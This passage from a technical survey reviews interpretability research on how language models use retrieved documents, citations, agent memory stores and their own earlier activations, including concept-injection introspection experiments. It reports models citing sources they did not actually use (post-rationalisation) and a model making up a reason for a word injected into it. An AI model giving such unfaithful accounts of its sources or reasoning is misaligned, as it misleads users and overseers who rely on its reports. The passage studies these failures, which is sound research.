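Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for two larger groups of heads: in-context heads, which help a model answer from a passage, and parametric heads, which help it answer from training. They started from the model's answer and passed credit backwards through the network, using a method called AttnLRP. The score of head *h* for an answer *y* is the sum of the positive credit that its output receives:

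$$R_h(y)=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\max\big(r_{ik}^{h}(y),0\big)$$

Here *r* is the credit for number *k* of the head's output at position *i*. They then compared two situations. In one, a passage contains a false answer and the model repeats it. In the other, there is no passage and the model gives the true answer:

$$D_h=\mathbb E_{\text{passage}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{no passage}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

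The 100 heads with the highest *D<sub>h</sub>* are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. Because the score ignores negative credit, it could miss heads that support one answer by suppressing the other, like those in Ortu and colleagues' experiment.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 20 heads from the relevant group reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had little effect. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced performance about as much as removing 100 retrieval heads selected by the copy-based score. Removing the parametric heads had little effect when a passage was available, and slightly improved performance when the passage was false.

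The separation is incomplete. Removing in-context heads also made answers worse when there was no passage, probably because some of these heads process the question and its instructions.

### When the document and training agree

In ordinary use, a retrieved document often confirms what the model learned in training. Conflict experiments may be a poor guide to these cases. When the prompt correctly names Apple, there is no conflicting answer for the heads that lowered the score for "Google" to suppress. The model could also use both sources at once. If either is sufficient, like the two copies of a fact at tokens 6 and 7 in the earlier example, blocking one would leave the answer unchanged.

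Kahardipraja and colleagues selected attention heads using false passages and questions without passages, then tested them on passages that contained the true answer. Removing the in-context heads clearly reduced performance, including on TriviaQA, which they had not used to select the heads. At least some of the heads identified using false passages therefore also matter when the passage is correct.

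Removing the in-context heads does not show that the model needed the passage for facts it had learned in training. The test included questions that the model could not have answered from training, and removing these heads also impairs its processing of the question. A better test would use only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, and would block the route from the passage, the recall route, and both together. If the answer changed only when both were blocked, either route alone would have been enough to produce it.

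### Two scores for unsupported answers

ReDeEP is a method for detecting answers that a retrieved document does not support. It assigns one score to the model's use of the document and another to its use of knowledge from training. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied both scores to questions about companies' financial reports.

The external context score starts with a sentence *r* of the response. For head *h* in layer *l*, it finds the part of the document that receives the most attention from *r*, then measures how similar the two are in meaning:

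$$c^*=\arg\max_c A^{l,h}(r,c),\qquad \text{ECS}_r^{l,h}=\cos\big(e(r),e(c^*)\big)$$

Here *A* is the attention from the sentence to a part *c* of the document, *e* turns text into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine is higher for more similar vectors.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP layer changes the prediction. It applies the logit lens before and after the layer and compares the two probability distributions:

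$$\text{PKS}_t^l=\text{JSD}\big(p(x_t^{\text{mid},l}),\,p(x_t^{l})\big)$$

*x*<sup>mid</sup> is the residual stream just before the MLP, and *x* is the residual stream just after it. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The score for a sentence is the average over its tokens *t*.

Tan and colleagues calculated both scores with Qwen3-0.6B. Unsupported responses had lower context scores and, in the later layers, higher parametric scores. Tan and colleagues then trained a classifier on the scores and compared it with models that read the document and the response and judged whether the document supported the response.

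| Detector | F1 on responses by Qwen3-0.6B | F1 on responses by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| Classifier using the two scores | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 31.5 | 44.8 |

The classifier did well for such a small model, although more than a third of the responses it flagged were false alarms. But its labels recorded whether the document supported a response, not where the response came from. If a model produces "Kampala" from its training and the document happens to contain the same answer, the correct label is "supported".

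Qwen3-0.6B's activations can help judge whether GPT-4.1 mini's response fits the document, but they cannot show what GPT-4.1 mini used to write the response. The parametric score is also ambiguous, because an MLP layer can change a prediction by processing information that attention has just brought from the document.

### Deleting parts of the context

Another approach changes the context and observes the answer, without looking inside the model. ContextCite, introduced by Cohen-Wang and colleagues in 2024, divides the context into parts, usually sentences, and removes random combinations of them. For each combination, it measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer, then fits a linear model to the results:

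$$\min_{b,w}\sum_i\big(f(v_i)-b-w\cdot v_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The vector *v<sub>i</sub>* contains a 1 for each sentence kept in trial *i* and a 0 for each one removed. *f* is the log-odds of the original answer, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the estimated effect of sentence *j*. The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

The random combinations help when information is repeated. Suppose two sentences each contain the answer, and the log-odds are 4 if at least one remains and −2 if neither does. Removing only one sentence leaves the log-odds at 4. But across all four combinations, the log-odds average 4 when a given sentence is kept and 1 when it is removed, so each sentence gets a weight of 3 (ignoring the last term).

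Predictions for new combinations show how well the linear model fits. In this example, it predicts 5.5 with both sentences, 2.5 with one and −0.5 with neither. Every prediction is off by 1.5, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent a case where either sentence alone is enough.

One later method, from 2025, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's output changes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, note that methods of this kind often need a lot of computation and that removing whole sentences can miss finer influences.

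Knowledge from training creates a harder problem. If the model learned in training that Kampala is the capital, the log-odds may stay at 4 even after every sentence is removed, in which case all the weights will be zero. This shows that the model can answer without the document, but it may still have used the document when it was there. Removing the text could have made the model switch to recall, much as backup heads can take over after an ablation.

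### Correct citations to unused documents

Many applications ask a model to cite its sources. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. If a model recalls that Berlin is Germany's capital and then finds a document that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation.

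Researchers looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A phrase on its own is not evidence for a claim, so the model should not cite the altered document for that claim.

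| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure covers only phrases planted in relevant documents, in cases where the model repeated the original statement, so it does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document may also partly support the claim once it contains the phrase. The contrast with random documents still suggests that a matching phrase in a plausible document is often enough for the model to cite it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer, which only an internal analysis could check.

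Van Dort and Heuss studied citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by patching activations between two kinds of run. One kind included a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included a document that stated an unrelated fact of the same form. They measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

An important signal began at "Uganda" in the document and continued at "Uganda" in the question. Patching the second position could restore or break the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. Many heads and MLP layers in the middle of the model then contributed. Corrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must be met together.

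The activation at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that name matching may partly determine whether the model cites a document, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. But the comparison favours this explanation because the unrelated documents usually lacked the name in the question. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether the model responds only to the name. They also did not trace how the model produced its answer, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap.

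Increasing the outputs of the identified components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations on simple questions. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, a 30% increase raised the number answered correctly with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124. Such changes can make citations more accurate without making them more faithful, because they affect whether the model cites a document, not whether it used the document.

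### Documents converted into weights

Parametric RAG blurs the distinction between context and training. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, normally places retrieved documents in the prompt. Parametric RAG instead converts each document *d<sub>i</sub>* into a small change to the weights, Δθ<sub>i</sub>. When a question *q* arrives, the software adds the changes for the retrieved documents to the model's weights θ:

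$$y=\arg\max_y P\Big(y\mid q;\ \theta+\sum_i\Delta\theta_i\Big)$$

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wu, Han et al., 2025) tests a version of retrieval-augmented generation that trains a separate change to the MLP layers for each document. Each change is trained on the document, one rewrite of it, and three questions with answers. The prompt contains only the question, so attention heads have no document to attend to and ContextCite has no sentence to remove.

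Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 33.3% accuracy on four older sets of questions with documents in its weights, 31.3% with documents in the prompt and 27.9% with neither. The model might have already known many of the answers, so Tang and colleagues wrote 600 questions about news articles published in 2025, after the models' training data ended.

| Form of the article | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
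| Not supplied | 8.5% | 15.8% |
| Change to the weights | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| Text in the prompt | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| Both | 71.2% | 77.2% |

Changing the weights conveyed only a small part of the news. The older tests also used a search program that sometimes returns the wrong documents, whereas the news test supplied the right passages directly. This may explain some of the contrast.

The advantage of combining text in the prompt with document-specific changes could come from learning the style of the task rather than the document's content. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained one general change on examples from many documents. On one set of questions that required several facts, adding the general change to text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 28.3% to 47.3%. Text with document-specific changes reached 40.0%. The document-specific changes kept their advantage in most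 of the other comparisons, so they seem to add some information about the document as well.

Tang and colleagues also calculated the parametric knowledge score, which rose mainly in the later layers when they added a document to the weights. A higher score indicates that the MLP layers are contributing more, but it doesn't show whether a fact came from the original training or was added moments earlier.

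The formula suggests a better way to trace these additions, which is to leave out one Δθ<sub>i</sub> and see whether the answer changes, as ContextCite does with sentences. A researcher can do this as long as the software stores each Δθ<sub>i</sub> separately, but not if it permanently merges the changes into the weights and keeps no record of them. The document's contents would then be knowledge from training, even if they came from an external store.

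## Memories stored outside the model and returned as text

Many agents (language models that use tools and work through tasks in several steps) write notes for themselves in an external store. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* that this kind of memory affects the output only through the text the system retrieves, because the weights don't change. An answer may therefore depend on a note written weeks earlier, even though the activations that produced the note no longer exist.

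### The write-manage-read loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading:

$$a_t=\pi\big(x_t,R(M_t,x_t),g_t\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=U(M_t,x_t,a_t,o_t,r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x<sub>t</sub>*, and *R* retrieves entries from the store *M<sub>t</sub>*. The model π uses them, together with its goals *g<sub>t</sub>*, to choose an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. *U* then updates the store using environment feedback *o<sub>t</sub>* and any reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. At the next step, *R* retrieves from the updated store, so one bad write can affect many later steps.

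Early versions of mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, worked in four stages:

1. Write: the model reads a conversation and lists facts about the user.
2. Manage: the software finds up to five similar entries for each new fact. The model compares the fact with them and chooses to add, update, delete or leave the store unchanged.
3. Retrieve: when the user asks a question, a separate embedding model turns it into a vector, and the software returns the five entries with the most similar vectors.
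4. Read: the model answers from those entries.

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that they live in Leeds and in March that they have moved to York. In May they ask for a dentist near home, and the assistant suggests one in Leeds. An error at any stage could have caused this.

| Stage that failed | What went wrong | City in the entries read in May |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The model did not list the move as a fact | Leeds |
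| Manage | The model listed the move but left the store unchanged | Leeds |
| Retrieve | The store held both entries, but the search returned only the older one | Leeds |
| Read | The search returned both entries, but the model used the older one | Leeds and York |

In the first three cases, the final call works correctly. Its prompt names only Leeds, and a patching experiment would correctly show that the answer depends on that word, but it would not explain the mistake. The errors in writing and managing the memory happened in other model calls, in March, and the retrieval error happened outside the language model. Only text passes from one stage to the next, so tracing the May call cannot lead back to the March conversation. To find the error, a researcher needs a record of the text at every handover. They could then correct one handover at a time, rerun the later stages and see which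 correction changes the answer to York.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a managing error. Qwen3-0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while Qwen3-8B left the fact unchanged. After the overwrite, no later call could have recovered the fact from the store.

Mem0, the company behind the system, replaced this algorithm in April 2026 with one that only adds facts. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) ran 55 conversation histories through a later version, and all 11,651 resulting entries were additions. The new version cannot overwrite the entry about the car, but it keeps the entries for both Leeds and York, so the answer depends more on which entries are retrieved and how the model reads them.

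### Circuits for writing, managing and reading

Mao and colleagues looked inside the separate model calls. They studied the earlier mem0 and A-MEM, which stores linked notes with keywords, on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated the mem0 analysis on two Gemma 3 models. The conversations came from LongMemEval, a test with 500 questions about long chat histories.

Each prompt ended just before the first informative token. In the managing stage, for example, the next token had to begin ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. For each stage and model, they built 200 attribution graphs with transcoder features, using only cases the model got right. They selected the ten features that recurred most often, set them to zero on held-out cases, and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred token. The causal gap compares this change with the effect of removing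 random active features from the same layers:

$$\text{gap}=\big|\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}}-\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\big|$$

For managing in Qwen3-0.6B, removing the selected features lowered the probability by 0.209 on average, while removing random ones raised it by 0.050, a gap of 0.259.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
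| Qwen3-4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The writing and reading gaps in Qwen3-0.6B are too small to distinguish from zero. Mao and colleagues call this pattern "control before content", meaning that the smallest models have detectable features for deciding what to do with a memory, but not for extracting a fact or reading one. The output format may explain part of the pattern, because managing is a choice between four words, while a fact or an answer can begin in many ways. In A-MEM, where writing produces keywords and tags, even Qwen3-0.6B had a sizeable writing gap, so Mao and colleagues claim the pattern only for mem0.

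Qwen3-0.6B answered 34.0% of the questions correctly in the full mem0 system, compared with 57.4% for Qwen3-8B. The smaller model can evidently read some memories, although the study detected no circuit for doing so. The method traced only features in the MLP layers and kept attention weights frozen, both in the graphs and during the interventions. The work on retrieval heads shows that attention heads can copy a fact from a retrieved entry to the answer, and this method could miss them.

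Removing only ten features may also miss a computation that is spread over many. When Mao and colleagues removed 100 features, the writing gap in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.224 to 0.358, while the gap in Qwen3-4B hardly changed. They ran this test only on the three larger models, so the smallest may still have a widely spread circuit. The gap also depends on the transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, switching to a different set lowered the reading gap from 0.33 to 0.22. The Qwen3 models used two types of transcoder, so their gaps are hard to compare precisely.

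### Late-layer features shared by writing and reading

In the models with 4 billion or more parameters, writing and reading both relied on a group of features in the last few layers, which Mao and colleagues call a hub. In Qwen3-8B, removing one hub feature reduced the answer's probability about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from the same layer. However, the overlap between stages was modest, with scores that correspond to six shared features between the top 30 for writing and the top 30 for reading, and three between the top 30 for writing and the top 30 for managing.

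The most common hub feature in Qwen3-8B was also among the top five at every stage of A-MEM, including the managing stage, where A-MEM also rewrites the descriptions of related notes. The hub therefore seems to be involved when a model produces content from its context, whichever memory system supplies the prompt.

To find out what the hub carries, Mao and colleagues copied the values of ten hub features from one reading prompt into an unrelated one, at the last token. In Qwen3-8B, this changed the preferred token in 110 of 200 cases, while copying control features from the same layers changed none. The model never gave the answer to the first prompt, as it should have if the hub held the answer itself.

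They infer that the hub carries a state that ties the output to the supplied context. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that mismatched values in these features disrupt the rest of the computation. The controls do not rule this out, because the controls may matter less to the output anyway. The same transplant changed no predictions in Qwen3-4B and only ten in Qwen3-14B. The lookback experiments are much better evidence that an activation carries content, because they moved a particular drink from one story to another.

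Mao and colleagues also argue that the hub exists without any memory system, and that presenting text as a memory activates a memory-specific direction within it. They calculated this direction by comparing hub activations with and without a memory, then added it to the activations on prompts where the memory contradicted the model's training. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, this moved the log-probability margin 0.10 towards the memory's answer. In another, it moved the margin 2.30 away from that answer. They describe the second result as dampening, although both experiments used the same positive multiplier. These conflicting results leave the claim of a memory-specific direction poorly supported.

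### Identifying the stage that failed

Mao and colleagues turned the features into a diagnostic for wrong answers. On the final reading prompt, it removes 30 features associated with writing, then 30 with managing, then 30 with reading. The removal that most lowers the probability of the model's answer identifies the stage at fault. They tested the diagnostic on 193 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly.

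| Method | Correct stage identified |
|---|---|
| Circuit diagnostic | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek model reading the full record | 73.1% |
| Probe on activations, trained on labelled failures | 67.4% |
| Classifier on data from the pipeline, trained on labelled failures | 63.4% |
| Uncertainty of the output | 51.5% |
| Rules based on the answer's wording | 45.4% |

The lead over DeepSeek is six of the 193 cases. The paper reports 51.0% accuracy for always choosing the most common stage, but that stage, reading, accounts for only 79 cases, or 40.9%. The diagnostic's accuracy was 57.1% in Qwen3-4B and 70.4% in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 65% to 75% when the system retrieved more or fewer entries than the usual five.

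The diagnostic never examines the calls that wrote or managed the memory, so it can detect their errors only through signs in the final call, such as retrieved text that lacks the answer. It therefore classifies failures rather than tracing them through all the stages. It also has no category for retrieval failures. If the store held the right fact but the answer was wrong, the correct label was "reading", even if the search had not returned the fact. For the dentist question, a developer with access to the store could distinguish storage, retrieval and reading failures by checking whether the store contains York and whether the search returned it.

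### Raw records and condensed lessons

Another way to study stored memories is to change the entries and observe what the agent does. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four agent systems, 13 models and nine environments, which included web tasks, household tasks in a text simulation, mathematics and factual questions. The agents learned from raw experience, which is a step-by-step record of an earlier task, and from condensed experience, which is a summary or general lesson drawn from such records.

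They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience causes a significant change in its behaviour. Besides leaving out each kind of experience completely, they made these changes:

| Intervention | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading but remove the records | Keep the heading but remove the lessons |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | – |
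| Corrupt | – | Alter key parts, such as the actions |
| Irrelevant | Use records of unrelated tasks | Use a generic text unrelated to the task |
| Filler | – | Use meaningless characters |

When agents had both raw records and condensed lessons from past experience, removing or replacing the raw records lowered performance on most tasks, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. The pattern was the same in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and in stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

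The raw records might have made the lessons redundant, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores only condensed lessons. Removing the lessons reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless characters had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. The agent apparently benefited mostly from having a block of text in that place rather than from the lessons' content.

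On some tasks, changing either kind of experience made little difference. On a test that requires combining facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with its experience intact and 63 to 65 under the seven interventions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from training. They also found that many condensed lessons were too vague to guide an action and that, by a gradient-based measure, these lessons had little influence on the output in any layer.

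Condensed lessons do sometimes affect what agents do. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks on which an agent succeeded without the lessons but failed with them. In 79.2% of such failures by Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, the lessons had distracted it from the user's goal. The average success rate can stay the same despite such effects, because lessons may help on some tasks and harm on others, or change the agent's behaviour without changing the result.

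### Dependence on an entry and correct use of its content

The ReasoningBank results show why removing an entry is a weak test of whether an agent used the entry's content. Suppose the assistant now correctly suggests a dentist in York. If deleting the entry about York changes the answer, the answer depended on the entry being present. If replacing the entry with an unrelated note of the same length also changes the answer, then having some text of that length in its place is not enough to produce the original answer. The most informative test is to change "York" to "Bath" in the entry. If the assistant then suggests a dentist in Bath, it took the city from the entry.

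This last test works because it predicts a particular new answer. A test that corrupts an entry predicts only that performance will get worse, which could also happen because strange text disrupts the model's processing. General lessons are harder to test this way, since advice such as "check the filters first" can affect many steps without determining the outcome.

An assistant can rely entirely on an entry's content and still use it incorrectly, as when it follows the outdated entry about Leeds. Correct use also requires the assistant to choose York over Leeds when it has both entries, and to ignore both when the user asks about a dentist for a relative in another city.

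### Causal Memory Intervention

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses interventions to choose which memories an agent should see. Causal Memory Intervention runs the model without any memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. It scores the three answers and calculates two differences:

$$\text{utility}=s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{none}},\qquad \text{stability}=s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{altered}}$$

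The method selects a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is at least zero. The entry about York might raise the score on the dentist question from 0 to 1, while an altered entry about Bath leaves it at 0. Both differences would then be 1.

Srivastava's formula for stability gives 0 if the altered memory helps just as much as the original, and 1 if the alteration removes the whole benefit. A high value therefore indicates that the original wording or content mattered. Srivastava describes stability as a check that a memory's benefit survives the alteration, but the formula does not measure this.

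The test set had 87 questions and 491 memories labelled useful, irrelevant or harmful. Useful memories raised the score by an average of 0.307, while irrelevant and harmful ones changed it by −0.009 and −0.033. The average stability of useful memories was only 0.027, so the altered versions helped almost as much as the originals. Either the alterations usually left the important fact intact, or the scores did not depend much on it.

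Selecting memories this way gave an average answer score of 0.846, compared with 0.839 for ordinary similarity search. The method never selected a harmful memory, while similarity search selected 53 of the 54 in the test set. But the method also used the labels to filter out harmful memories, so this result does not show that the interventions alone can find them. The scoring also requires the correct answer, which an agent does not have when a user asks a new question.

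### Memories that the search never returns

A test of this kind tells a system nothing about memories that never become candidates. Behnam and Wang separate the value of a memory *m* for a question *q* into two factors:

$$U(m\mid q)=P(m\in R\mid q)\times U_R(m\mid q)$$

A memory's value is the probability that the search returns it multiplied by its effect on the answer's score when returned. If a memory has a 20% chance of being returned and then raises the score by 0.5, its value is 0.1. A memory that the search never returns has a value of 0, however helpful it would have been.

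Suppose a system estimates the value of the York entry by comparing the model's answers with and without it in the store. If the search never returns the entry, the model receives the same prompt both times, and the estimated effect is zero. The system might then delete the one entry that could have corrected its answer. In the LongMemEval questions that Behnam and Wang tested, the search never returned 54% of the memories needed for the answers, even when they randomly removed other memories from the store. On LoCoMo, another test with long conversations, the figure was 67%.

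Causal Memory Policy solves this by randomising retrieval. In the LongMemEval experiment, the model could read six memories at a time. The usual search filled four places, and the other two went to memories drawn from a pool of about 32. Over 90 runs, each memory in the pool received five or six random placements. The estimated effect is the average score when the memory was present minus the average score when it was absent:

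$$\hat U_R(m)=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t:\,m\text{ present}}Y_t-\frac{1}{T-n_m}\sum_{t:\,m\text{ absent}}Y_t$$

Here *T* is the number of runs, *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number in which the memory was present, and *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the score of the answer in run *t*.

One question was about which streaming service a user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, and a memory needed to answer it mentioned a free trial the month before. The search ranked this memory 23rd of 458. In all 90 runs with memories randomly deleted from the store, it was left out of the prompt, so its estimated effect was 0. With six random placements, the estimate was +0.704 (standard error 0.329).

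On the LongMemEval questions, randomising the store ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one with probability 0.54, barely better than chance. Randomising retrieval raised that probability to 0.66. The two methods did equally well on memories that the search nearly always returned, which supports the explanation that the difference came from memories that otherwise never reached the model.

The experiments also show that a memory can be necessary for an answer and still do harm on its own. One question asked how many hours a user had spent gaming in total. The answer was 140, but a memory that mentioned ten hours on one game had an estimated effect of −0.256 because the model tended to answer ten instead. On questions that needed several memories, accuracy stayed near 0.2 until the model had all of them, then rose to 0.73. Testing memories one at a time can therefore underestimate those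 that help only in combination, much as restoring one activation can fail when a circuit needs two.

Behnam and Wang built the pool knowing which memories the questions required, and the practical selection rules they tried missed nearly all of those memories. They criticise Causal Memory Intervention for using the correct answer to select memories, but their own experiments also score answers against a reference. A deployed system would need another measure of success.

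A system also cannot use the estimates to decide which memories to keep. On LoCoMo, 77 of 109 needed memories were relevant to only one of about 30 questions. Averaging the estimates over all the questions makes such a memory look almost worthless, but using each memory's highest estimate makes nearly every memory look worth keeping. A memory's effect on some questions barely predicted its effect on others. For example, the York entry may be essential when the user asks for a dentist but have no effect on anything else they ask that month.

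## A model's access to its own earlier activations

After the model answers "key" to the box prompt, a user might ask whether it meant to say that. If the model says yes, it may be drawing on activations from before it wrote the word, which already made "key" a likely answer. It could also infer this from the text, as anyone reading the conversation could, because the first sentence puts a key in the red box.

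An ordinary conversation cannot show which of these two routes a model used. With fixed weights, the text so far determines every earlier activation. This holds even when tokens are sampled at random, because each sampled token becomes part of the text. Any correct statement about the earlier activations could therefore, in principle, come from the text alone.

The difference between the routes is also a matter of degree, because later tokens can reach earlier text only through cached states. These states encode little more than the words in early layers, but in later layers they may encode what the model expected to come next. The question is whether a model's answer depends on what it computed about the text or only on the words in it.

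A model can sometimes appear to know about its own activations by using only the input text. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had calculated from its activations, which looked like knowledge of those activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has computed anything. The classifiers predicted one type of label at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. For another type, the researchers chose labels that no longer matched any property of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

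The same weakness appeared in a test where models predicted whether they would follow the context or their training. Llama-3-70B picked the correct one of three categories 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that saw only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

### Concept injection

To separate the routes, researchers change the earlier activations and leave the text alone. If the model's answer changes, it must depend on the changed activations. The usual method, concept injection, adds a vector that stands for a word to the residual stream:

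$$v_c=a_c-\bar a,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v_c$$

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained *a<sub>c</sub>* from the activation just before the answer to prompts such as "Tell me about bread". The average *ā* comes from the same prompt with 100 other words in place of "bread", and α sets the strength of the injection.

In the best-known test, researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations and ask whether it detects one. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and named the injected word about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. But the injection continued while the model wrote its answer, so the test does not distinguish access to earlier activations from the effect of current ones.

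### The prior-intention experiment

In another experiment, Lindsey changed only activations from before the answer. The user gives the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks for the word that comes to mind. The researcher then writes an answer, such as "bread", in the model's place. In the next turn, the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually apologise or call it an accident.

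When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. As a control, Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the match between the vector and the answer mattered. In another control, Lindsey injected the matching vector after the answer, at the tokens of the follow-up question. This did not produce a similar effect, so the presence of "bread" in the activations was not enough by itself.

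The experiment tested nine released Claude models on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was an apology. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine, showed the largest drop in apologies, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey graphs the rates without giving exact figures. The comparison uses each model's best combination of layer and strength, which tends to overstate the effect.

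Injection worked best at a layer just past the middle of Opus 4.1. Injecting about two thirds of the way through, the best point for detecting "thoughts", had no effect here. Lindsey infers that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. One untested suggestion is that an attention head compares the word in the answer with the word the model had been about to produce, much as the heads Kamath and colleagues studied compare "banana" with a colour.

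The evidence does not show that the injected state was an intention. The vector may instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" became a reasonable response to it. The model could then accept the word without using any record of what it had been about to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence exactly, so the injection had not replaced the sentence's words. But a model could pass that check and still associate the sentence with bread. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

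### Removing the concept before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used the key-value cache to limit an injection to earlier tokens. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers.

1. The first message tells the model that a researcher can inject concepts into its activations. While the model processes this message and a fixed reply, the researchers add a concept vector in layers 21 to 42.
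2. They remove the vector but keep the cache.
3. They add a question about whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, followed by the opening words "The answer is".
4. They measure the probability that the next token is "yes".

The vector never acts directly on the question or the answer, so any effect must come through the cached states of the first turn. The results are averages over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector.

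Without further explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explains how cached states carry information forward and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document therefore increased correct "yes" answers much more than false positives.

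Accuracy here is the average of the rates for the two kinds of trial. With the document, it is (39.9 + 99.2) / 2, or about 69.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two larger models responded very differently to the same document.

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

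Llama's false-positive rate rose to 97% with the document. Its accuracy fell below 50%, meaning it was less likely to say "yes" after an injection than without one.

Even in the main model, the document's benefit did not depend on an accurate account of the experiment. When the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the weights, accuracy with the document was 84%, higher than with the true description. On a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text of the same length. But a model could answer this question correctly just because the concept was influencing it, without detecting that anyone had intervened.

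The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model than in its answers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny such experiences, but they did not test this.

### Identifying the injected concept

They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list that they reshuffled between trials. A tendency to say "bread" would not help, because the answer had to be a number. They measured success as mutual information:

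$$I=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

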